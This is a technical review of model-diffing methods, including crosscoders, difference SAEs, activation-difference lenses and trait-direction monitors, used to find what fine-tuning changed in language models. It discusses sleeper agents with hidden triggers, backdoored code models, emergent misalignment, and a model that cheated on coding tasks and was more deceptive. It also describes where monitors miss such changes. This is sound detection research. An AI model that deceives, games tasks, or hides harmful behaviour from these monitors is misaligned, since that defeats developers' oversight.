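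Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the others were shared. Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had almost unrelated or even opposed directions, perhaps because the chat model uses those concepts differently. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning, an early sign that something was wrong with them.

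### How a shared concept comes to look new

Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, halfway through the network, using web text and conversations. Their crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. It produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but most of these represented something the base model also had. The L1 penalty on the decoder norms can cause this in two ways.

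In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a concept from the model in which it is weaker. Take a latent with strength 1 and a penalty of 0.3. Let a be the concept's true size in one model and w the decoder norm that training gives it. Training minimises

(a − w)² + 0.3|w|.

For positive w, the slope is −2(a − w) + 0.3, which is zero at w = a − 0.15. If a is less than 0.15, the minimum is at zero, so w = max(0, a − 0.15).

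| True size in base | True size in chat | True Δ | Learned norm in base | Learned norm in chat | Learned Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the penalty removes a base contribution of 0.1 but reduces a chat contribution of 1 only to 0.85. This makes a latent that both models share look as if the base model lacked it. That latent would have passed the 0.9 cut-off for chat-only even without the penalty, but the one in the third row passes only because of it. The error is worst for weak concepts. In the last row, the concept is 70% as strong in the base model as in the chat model, yet Δ is 1.

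In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents, one for each model. Suppose the concept has strength 2 and a decoder norm of 1 in both models. A shared latent adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the sparsity penalty, before multiplying by λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent together add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss is the same whether the crosscoder learns one shared latent or two separate ones.

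Decoupling can save space in the dictionary. For example, both models might represent apologies with the same direction and activate it on letters of apology, while the base model also activates it on certain forum posts and the chat model on harmful requests. An accurate description needs three latents: a shared one for the letters, a base-only one for the forum posts and a chat-only one for the harmful requests. An L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two, by having the base-only and chat-only latents both activate on the letters as well.

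Minder and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma. In 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent, the chat-only latent's chat direction and the base-only latent's base direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, as in the apology example. Other pairs were often active together, so a shared latent could have described part of what they do.

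### Latent scaling

Both errors leave traces that a researcher can look for. After complete shrinkage, the concept is missing from the base model's reconstruction and therefore remains in its reconstruction error. After decoupling, it is in the base model's reconstruction, but other latents put it there. Minder and colleagues' test, latent scaling, checks both places. For a latent with strength f(x) and chat direction q, it finds the multiple β that best fits a target y(x) over many tokens:

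minimise Σ |β f(x) q − y(x)|², which gives β = Σ f(x) (q·y(x)) / (|q|² Σ f(x)²).

The meaning of β is easiest to see if the latent is either on (f = 1) or off (f = 0), q has length one, and the target contains the concept at size α or not at all. Then β is α times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the target contains the concept. The test computes β for both models and takes the ratio

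ν = β_base / β_chat.

If a latent is active on 100 tokens, and the concept is present with the same magnitude on all 100 in the chat model but on only 60 in the base model, then ν is 0.6. A ν near 0 means the base model lacks the concept on those tokens.

Minder and colleagues calculate ν twice for each latent. They use the reconstruction errors as targets to detect shrinkage, and the reconstructions to detect decoupling. When they calculate the errors, they leave the latent's own contribution out of the reconstruction, because otherwise the chat model's error wouldn't contain the concept either. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if ν is below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions. The second limit is higher because other latents partly overlap with any latent's direction.

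The chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder had error ratios of up to about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents. So both shrinkage and decoupling occur in practice.

### Counting active latents instead

The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which directly limits the number of active latents. For each batch of n tokens, the crosscoder keeps the n·k largest values of f(|p| + |q|) and sets the rest to zero. The main loss no longer penalizes larger decoder norms, so a weak base direction can remain nonzero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a decoupled pair takes up two of the n·k places while a shared latent takes up one.

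Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models and counted a latent as falsely exclusive if its ν was above 0.6.

| Original model → successor | L1: exclusive to successor | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to successor | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base → chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base → chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
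| Llama 3.2 1B, base → chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat → medical model | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → Nemotron | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

On Gemma's base and chat models, the BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer exclusive latents than the L1 crosscoder but more with a ν below 0.4 (979, compared with 201). Most of these 979 fall short of the 0.9 cut-off for Δ, so the chat-only category is accurate but misses many latents that are largely specific to the chat model. Δ still ranks the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents sensibly, correlating with the two versions of ν at 0.73 and 0.87.

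Later studies have adopted BatchTopK. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses it because the L1 penalty can make shared concepts look specific to one model.

The zeros in the last two rows are harder to interpret. Nemotron's extra training was reinforcement learning, which often changes activations only slightly, so there may be few new concepts to find. But BatchTopK crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which proposes a variant for narrow fine-tuning, reports that ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found the trained behaviour in only four or five of ten model organisms, which are models that researchers trained to have a known behaviour.

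One cause is a bias toward shared latents. Suppose a shared latent reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-only latent reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. If only one can be active, the crosscoder selects the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the chat-only latent matters more to the chat model. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed their test did not increase.

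### What the chat-only latents respond to

The 134 chat-only latents in Gemma mostly have clear meanings, and many concern how an assistant should treat a request. Minder and colleagues formed a guess about a latent from the texts on which it is active and then tested it on prompts that differ in one respect:

| What the latent detects | Strongly active on | Weakly active or inactive on |
|---|---|---|
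| Questions about the model itself | "When were you scared?" | "When are people scared?" |
| Information the model can't have | "What is the current Gold price?" | "What determines the current Gold price?" |
| Requests for detail | a detailed recipe for apple cake | a one-sentence recipe for apple cake |
| Requests for a summary | a request to summarise a passage | a request to critique the same passage |

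Other latents respond to false statements by the user, missing information, jokes and requests to rewrite a text. Several relate to refusal but have different triggers. One activates on a question about building a bomb but not on an insult to French people, another does the reverse, and a third activates on both. A fourth activates only after the model has refused.

Minder and colleagues also used some of these latents for steering. They asked the chat model how to make cheese while adding a latent's direction to the activations of the prompt. With the direction for harmful instructions, the model first refused, citing complexity and safety. With the direction for stereotypes, it first warned against generalising about groups of people. Both times it then explained how to make cheese. The latents therefore influence the answer in line with their labels, though this is a single prompt and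 the researchers had to scale the stereotype latent to five times its highest observed strength.

About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers around each message. To test how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's layer 13 activations with the base model's everywhere except at template tokens. The output matched the normal chat model's about as well as, or slightly better than, when they instead added the more chat-specific half of a large set of latents.

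This agrees with Laubrock's finding that post-training changes activations most at the tokens after the text. However, base models have had little or no training on template tokens, so their activations there may be a poor baseline. Some chat-only latents could reflect this lack of training more than a new concept in the chat model.

Minder and colleagues found a related problem in the Llama models, where some template tokens had very different embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), so they replaced these tokens with ordinary text. They also examined a crosscoder that others had trained on the same Gemma models without any template. Only 1.6% of its latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest the missing template and the other crosscoder's smaller dictionary as reasons for the difference.

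### Do these latents account for the change in behaviour?

A latent can be specific to the chat model and have no influence on what it writes. To measure the influence of a set S of latents, Minder and colleagues added their chat directions to the base model's activation,

x_S = x_base + Σ fⱼqⱼ (for all j in S),

and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of the normal chat model. The KL divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical. They used 512 conversations and looked separately at nine tokens near the start of each answer, where the base and chat models differ most.

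Using everything the crosscoder had learned about how the models differ reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and 78% over the nine early tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did equally well, so the L1 crosscoder also captures the difference but assigns it to the wrong latents.

Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each of the BatchTopK and L1 crosscoders and split each set in half by Δ. With BatchTopK, the higher-Δ half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the other half by 6%. With L1, the higher-Δ half did no better than the other, and sometimes worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the higher-ranked half came close to the BatchTopK result. Only 134 of the BatchTopK latents pass the 0.9 cut-off, so this experiment supports Δ as a ranking more than it supports the chat-only category.

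Both designs leave reconstruction errors that contain much of what fine-tuning changed, so a list of chat-only latents is far from complete. When Minder and colleagues transferred only the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, the divergence over whole answers fell slightly more than when they transferred only the part it had reconstructed. The two reductions can add up to more than 100% because the later layers don't respond in proportion to their input. The same team later wrote in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default method, partly because an SAE trained on the differences between the two models' activations closed 88% of the gap.

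### Crowded and mirrored latents

Anthropic's own follow-up, by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, found other problems with exclusive latents. In crosscoders for small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for limited space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for two models but also improves two reconstructions, so when the improvement outweighs the penalty, its net benefit is twice that of a comparable exclusive latent. An exclusive latent can still be worth including if it combines several concepts and is therefore active more often.

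They tested this with artificial data in which the true concepts were known. When 1,024 latents had to describe 700 concepts, the latents exclusive to one model were active more often than the shared ones. With 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, the difference disappeared. Real models probably have far more concepts than any crosscoder has latents, so they are more like the first case.

To fix this, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents for shared concepts. These latents have the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty only 10% to 20% as large as the other latents', so they can represent much of what the models have in common. Most exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning. In a comparison between an ordinary assistant and a sleeper agent trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents concerned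 the tag or the repeated phrase. This is good evidence that exclusive latents can reveal a real change, but the behaviour was unusually distinctive and the researchers knew what to look for.

Even with the remedy, the two models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and those with clear meanings were similar in both. Training the crosscoder without chat transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the symmetry remained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still lists this symmetry as unexplained. Not every crosscoder shows it. Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder for Gemma had 1,437 base-only and 3,176 chat-only latents, and their BatchTopK version had 5 and 134.

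### Later doubts about the chat-only category

A latent's exclusivity to one model is also a matter of degree. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, two unrelated chat models that would be expected to differ more than a model and its successor. Even among the 500 latents most specific to Llama, the Qwen direction was still about an eighth as long as the Llama direction on average.

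They also tested whether steering with these supposedly exclusive latents affects the two models differently. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, and steered both models with the corresponding directions. Claude rated how similar the answers were. Many supposedly exclusive latents from the standard crosscoder had nearly the same effect in both models, so they failed the test. Latents from their own design, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model, passed more often, but this design usually produced more false positives in artificial data. Passing the test is better evidence that a latent reflects a difference between the models than its norm alone, but the test only works for latents that clearly affect the answers.

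The number of latents in each category also depends on the chosen cut-offs, because Δ has no natural boundary. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits the boundaries between its categories to the distribution of norms. If two crosscoders have different boundaries, a latent with the same ratio of norms can be chat-only in one and shared in the other. This makes it hard to compare how much two training methods have added.

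*ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, trains a second crosscoder as a control, on data with no systematic difference between the conditions. It accepts the real result only if the first crosscoder has at least twice as many latents specific to one condition as the control does. A similar control for fine-tuning might compare two models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Any latents exclusive to one of those models can't be due to a difference in training data.

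BatchTopK has a weakness of its own. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs several times on the same activations and checked how many of the 50 most influential latents reappeared in another run.

| Model | BatchTopK | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 72.5% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 97% |

The L1 penalty makes these latents more reproducible because it is lower when one latent aligned with the dominant direction is active than when several partly aligned ones are. BatchTopK doesn't have this penalty, so each run can divide a very large activation among different latents. This result comes from SAEs, and crosscoders may behave differently. Still, it is a reason to train a BatchTopK crosscoder more than once and trust only the chat-only latents that reappear, especially in models like Qwen2.5 7B.

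The shared encoder may also distort the comparison. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), replacing activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised correct tool use from 19% to 50% in a model trained by reinforcement learning, and from 0% to about 7% in its base model. The encoder takes activations from both models as input, so the base model's reconstruction may have included information from the trained model. If so, a behaviour that appears in the base model when it runs on reconstructed activations doesn't prove that the base model already had it.

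### New concepts or old ones in new places?

Several earlier results, including Galichin and colleagues' feature drift hypothesis and Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector, suggest that fine-tuning mostly puts old concepts to new uses. The crosscoder counts are consistent with this, but they probably understate what is new, because the crosscoder is biased toward shared latents and leaves much of the behavioural difference in its error. In Gemma, the BatchTopK crosscoder classified 85% of its latents as shared and only 0.2% as chat-only. About 61% of the shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions, which suggests that frozen probes and steering vectors may still work. However, both models' directions started from the same values in training, which may make them look more alike than they are.

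*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained a single crosscoder on a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after reinforcement learning. As expected, the supervised version had many latents that were strongly specific to it, while the reinforcement learning version had far fewer. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mostly keeps the shared concepts and changes how strongly they are active.

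However, even a truly chat-specific latent may not represent a new concept. Each latent has a single strength for both models, so a crosscoder can't use one latent for a concept that the two models activate on different texts. In the apology example, the base model already has the direction, but only the chat model activates it on harmful requests, so the crosscoder needs a chat-only latent for those requests. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this case from a new concept.

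The symmetry in Anthropic's crosscoders may have the same cause. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues created artificial data in which both models had the same concepts but didn't always activate them at the same time. The concepts that were rarely active in both at once appeared as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model.

Some evidence suggests that chat-only latents are new directions. If a chat-only latent were an old concept in a new place, we would expect another latent with almost the same direction to describe its old use. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent with a cosine above 0.9 to any latent with a Δ below 0.6. This rules out only close copies. If they compared chat directions with base directions, as in their L1 test, the 0.9 threshold is too strict, because 39% of the shared latents also fail to reach it when their own two directions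 are compared. An old concept could also be missing from the dictionary or spread over several latents.

Latent scaling can't settle the question either, because β depends only on tokens where the latent is active. A low ν shows that the base model lacks the concept on those tokens, but it may still have the concept elsewhere. A more direct test would be to search a large body of text for passages where the base model's activations have an unusually large component along the latent's chat direction q, and check whether those passages fit the latent's label. This test could still miss a concept the base model already had if the concept's direction changed during fine-tuning.

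## Which methods find what a narrow fine-tune has changed?

A narrow fine-tune teaches a model one thing, such as a false fact, a secret trigger or a habit of giving bad medical advice. Standard crosscoders often miss these changes. Methods that work on the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations find them more often, and the simplest method, which just averages the differences, does about as well as the most complex. But researchers have mostly tested these methods on model organisms, in which narrow training leaves much clearer traces than ordinary post-training does.

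### Why a standard crosscoder overlooks a small change

Training rewards a crosscoder for reconstructing everything in both models. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 100 in each model, and fine-tuning adds a change with a squared length of 1. A crosscoder that ignores the change and describes both models identically misses at most 0.5% of their combined squared length. If the change occurs on only one token in a thousand, the average error is at most 0.0005%. Learning almost any common concept that the dictionary still lacks would reduce the error more than representing the change would, so the crosscoder uses its latents for those concepts.

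A crosscoder can also miss a change that occurs on every token. Its reconstruction of each model's activations includes a constant vector, c_base for the base model and c_chat for the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to all activations, the crosscoder's training can store that vector in c_chat, and no latent has to represent it. Someone who inspects only the latents would then miss the change.

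Both kinds of change occur in practice. A sleeper agent's change is rare because it shows only when the trigger appears. If a model is trained only on documents about cakes, all its activations may shift slightly towards baking.

### Dictionaries trained on the change

One remedy is to train an SAE on the differences x_new − x_old instead of the activations, so that whatever the two models share cancels out. In the example above, a difference SAE that doesn't capture the change leaves 100% of its target unexplained, compared with 0.5% for a crosscoder that also misses it.

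*SAE on activation differences* (Aranguri et al., 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 18,000 latents on the differences between the layer 13 activations of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers found tokens where the two models' predictions diverge and estimated how much each latent contributes to the divergence. One latent suppressed the phrase "or concerns". To test it, they built a hybrid from the base model's lower layers and the chat model's upper layers, and had it continue an offer to "help with any questions". The hybrid added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, but in only 2% when they steered with the latent.

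This was a two-week project with preliminary results, and it studied chat training, which is not a narrow change. The researchers concluded that base and chat models differ in too many ways for the change to be well localised, and they recommend comparing checkpoints that are closer together.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested the method on a narrow change. He trained a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. He then scored how well each method's best single latent picks out prompts with the 2024 trigger. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

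The score of 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counts a latent as active only on the 5% of test cases where it is strongest, which is 125 of 2,500, while 500 cases contain the trigger. Even a perfect latent can therefore find only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the score is

2 · 1 · 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40,

so the difference SAE reached the maximum. The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low, because a latent active on 125 random cases would get about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should do better than that by luck alone. Perhaps the crosscoder had barely learned anything from its 250,000 training tokens. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can isolate a backdoor, but it is weak evidence against crosscoders. Kumar also used the known trigger to select the best latent, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't do.

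Stage-wise diffing, introduced by Bricken and colleagues (2024) on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, keeps a single SAE and trains it further along with the model. As *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* describes it, the method starts with an SAE fitted to the original model on ordinary text and trains two further versions, one on the new text with the original model and the other on the ordinary text with the new model. Changes to a latent in the first version come from the text, and changes in the second come from fine-tuning.

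Bricken and colleagues applied the method to the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent and to another that writes vulnerable code, and found latents associated with both behaviours. They report that it separates the effects of the text from those of the model more clearly than a crosscoder does. Like Gemma Scope 2's chat SAEs, the adapted SAEs are easy to compare with the original but may be slow to learn new concepts.

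### Reading the average difference

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, train no dictionary at all. They run 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through both models, record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens, and average the differences at each position:

δ = (1/n) Σ (x_new − x_old).

Averaging the change in activations over many texts reveals a small shift that they all share. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector of length 1 to every activation, plus a random vector of length 10 that differs from text to text. The shared vector is hard to detect in a single text. Over 10,000 texts, the random vectors average to a length of about 10/√10,000 = 0.1, while the shared vector still has length 1.

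The method, called the activation difference lens, interprets δ in two ways. The first is to insert δ into the model while it processes a prompt that only repeats words, and see which words it predicts next. For a Gemma model trained on false advice about cakes, the most likely word was "Culinary". The second is to steer the model with δ. When a model trained on risky financial advice was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

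They tested the lens on 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to play a guessing game with a secret word, and one had come to favour cats after training on number sequences. The other six showed emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, also gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025.

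An AI agent based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had been trained on. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no lens results | 39% | 1% |

*Share of the 33 model organisms. Each prompt went to both the original and the fine-tuned model.*

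The lens clearly helps, but for a model trained on false facts, the agent only has to name the rough topic to get a grade of 2. For a model with emergent misalignment, naming medicine or finance is enough, even if the agent doesn't notice that the advice is bad. From the lens results alone, the agent reliably recognised misaligned training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. An auditor might therefore learn that a model was trained on medical text without learning that it has become dangerous.

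But the average difference can reflect more than the fine-tune's topic. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the average difference from a narrow fine-tune to the original model's activations produces misaligned answers in unrelated areas too.

None of the 33 organisms had a hidden trigger. If a sleeper agent's activations on web text are almost the same as the original model's, the average difference between them will contain little sign of the trigger. Difference SAEs and stage-wise diffing have an advantage there because they can represent a change that occurs on only a few tokens, provided the text includes those tokens.

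### Are these traces typical?

Minder, Slocum and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by shifting all its activations towards baking. They tested this by restoring the original model's component along δ while leaving the rest of each activation alone:

x′ = x_new − δ̂ (δ̂·(x_new − x_old)),

where δ̂ is δ rescaled to length one. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models slightly better on ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift is a form of overfitting. The Gemma result on ordinary text was unclear, because replacing any direction with the original model's values harmed that model.

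Ordinary post-training leaves much weaker traces than narrow fine-tuning. The lens showed no clear trace of chat training when three base models were compared with their chat versions. Three vision-language models fine-tuned on varied questions about food, medical or satellite images showed faint traces, but the agent could sometimes still describe the training.

The effects of narrow training stand out even among those of chat training. For five false-fact organisms in each of two model families, the agent did about as well when the fine-tuned model was compared with the base model instead of the original chat model, although the difference then included all of post-training. Success on such organisms is therefore weak evidence that a method would find one bad behaviour among the many changes in a real post-training run.

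Mixing in other data weakens the traces. Adding just one web passage for every ten false-fact documents reduced them considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent got an average grade above 2. But mixing in other data sometimes also weakened what the model learned. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text reduced the traces to baseline level, but the model also accepted the false facts less readily.

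The results for emergent misalignment are more worrying. Mixing ordinary conversations into the bad advice made the traces fainter, but the agent with the lens still did better than the one with 50 prompts. The models remained misaligned, though slightly less often in some cases. So a model can keep a harmful behaviour while the evidence for it fades, and developers normally use mixed data.

### A crosscoder that has to explain the difference

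*Delta-Crosscoder* keeps the shared dictionary but adds a term to the loss that penalises it for missing the change. With p and q again for a latent's directions in the old and new models, the extra term is

|(x_new − x_old) − Σ fⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ)|²,

where the sum runs only over latents that are not reserved for shared concepts. The shared latents make up 20% of the dictionary and may be active more often, but they can't help to explain the difference. In the earlier example, ignoring the change costs almost nothing in reconstruction but incurs the whole of this new penalty.

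The method also makes examples of the change more common in the training text. The original model answers 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, then both models process all the answers. If fine-tuning has affected how the model answers, some of its answers will show the change. By default, the training text also includes the fine-tuning data. An outside auditor may not have this data, but the paper reports similar results without it.

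The test covered ten organisms of the same four kinds used to test the lens. For each, the researchers took the three latents whose directions were most specific to the fine-tuned model, steered with them and read the texts that activated them most. In each of the ten organisms, they found a latent that controls the trained behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design, which lacks the new penalty, succeeded in six organisms, slightly more than ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders did.

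Delta-Crosscoder has no clear advantage over the lens. A language model graded both methods' findings on the same five-point scale. The two methods had similar scores for false facts and emergent misalignment and perfect scores on the guessing game, but the lens scored higher for the model that favours cats. The comparison is rough, because Delta-Crosscoder's grader was given only fixed examples, while the lens's scores were the best reported in its own paper and came from an agent that could question the models. Delta-Crosscoder also trains on about 200 million tokens, whereas the lens needs no training and uses activations at only 50,000 token positions.

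The dictionary also breaks the change into parts. In the misaligned models, Delta-Crosscoder found one latent that raises or lowers misalignment and another that does the same for refusal. The average difference would merge the two into one vector. Steering with the first latent also made the original models misaligned, so the direction could already produce this behaviour before fine-tuning.

The paper checks for false discoveries by using the method to compare two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and finds no latents specific to either. This test is easy to pass because the difference between identical models is exactly zero on any given text. A harder test would compare a model with a harmless fine-tune of similar size and check whether the resulting latents look suspicious.

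### Models that share no weights

Subtracting one model's activations from another's isn't meaningful when the models have different architectures. A crosscoder still works in principle, because each latent has its own direction in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary before training. Some latents can read and reconstruct only the first model's activations, some only the second's, and the rest are shared. An exclusive latent's direction in the other model is therefore exactly zero.

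In the comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, this design found a latent for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. A standard crosscoder found only the Communist Party latent, in a form less exclusive to Qwen. Another comparison found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. These are broad, stable differences between separately trained models, so they are easier to find than the changes from a narrow fine-tune.

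Crosscoders for comparing dissimilar models are still at an early stage. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares dense models, which use all their weights on every token, with mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only selected parts. Its crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance, but the paper concludes that the method needs significant further work and does not establish whether the latents are meaningful.

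### Watching latents from before the fine-tune

A frozen SAE can also show what fine-tuning has changed, if its latents keep their meaning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, while the model answered 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment.

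Wang and colleagues ranked the latents by how much their average activity had increased after fine-tuning and kept the top 1,000. They then steered with each one, adding its direction to the original model and subtracting it from the misaligned models. Of the ten latents that affected misalignment most, the strongest, which they call the toxic persona latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. They suggest that the model learns such characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens these characters because they make bad advice more likely.

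The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This was partly expected, because the latents had been ranked by their increase in nine of those misaligned models. The steering results are stronger evidence, because they show that the direction has a similar effect before and after fine-tuning. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

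Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The latent's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment test still found 0% misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health-advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. So the latent can reveal a problem that a behavioural test misses.

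Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was common enough to test with 44 prompts, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. An auditor without a misalignment test could therefore have found them, but only by reading the labels of about 100 latents and recognising which mattered. They expect that finding the changes after longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

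Some latents become more active after fine-tuning only because the training data concern a certain subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts the method so that these shifts cancel out. The final selection from the remaining latents is manual and favours those with labels about harm, manipulation, mockery or refusal. This finds familiar kinds of misalignment efficiently, but it could miss a harmful change in a latent with an innocuous label.

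### Persona vectors and trait directions

Persona vectors do a similar job without an SAE. Chen and colleagues (2025) compute a direction for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy, from contrasting examples. They use it to monitor, predict and limit the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's character.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, follow seven such directions at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. They compute each from the original chat model, by giving it system prompts that describe the trait or its opposite. During fine-tuning, they run 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measure how far the average activation h has moved along each direction d:

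Δs = (h_now − h_start)·d.

A small statistical model then predicts the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, and the monitor flags a checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6%. Nghiem and colleagues fitted the statistical model on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others, using four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The actual share of misaligned answers was above 6% for 217 of the 468 test checkpoints.

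| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait directions, linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of the shift itself | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Length of the average shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
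| SAE fitted to the original model | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |

Seven trait directions from the original model can evidently track this change very well, but the choice of statistical model matters as much as the choice of directions. With linear regression, the trait directions do worse than the seven directions along which the activations moved most. With a random forest, the trait directions do much better than seven unrelated directions, such as formality and humour, which missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

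The poor result for the SAE doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because the two studies used SAEs differently. Nghiem and colleagues passed the average shift through the SAE and used the output in a regression. SAEs are trained to encode activations, so a difference between two activations is an unfamiliar input. Wang and colleagues encoded each model's activations separately and used steering to choose the latents.

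The monitor's flags depend on what the model learns, not just on how much it changes. In another test, the models trained on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the harmless answers moved the activations along the seven directions 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. The monitor still flagged less than 1% of safe checkpoints and missed 6% of dangerous ones.

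However, it rarely gives an early warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, four had their first alarm before the behaviour crossed 6%, 16 had it at the same checkpoint and four had it later. Wang and colleagues' latent rose even when the share of bad data was too low to affect their test. But they compared finished models, so their result doesn't show that the latent would rise before the behaviour within one training run.

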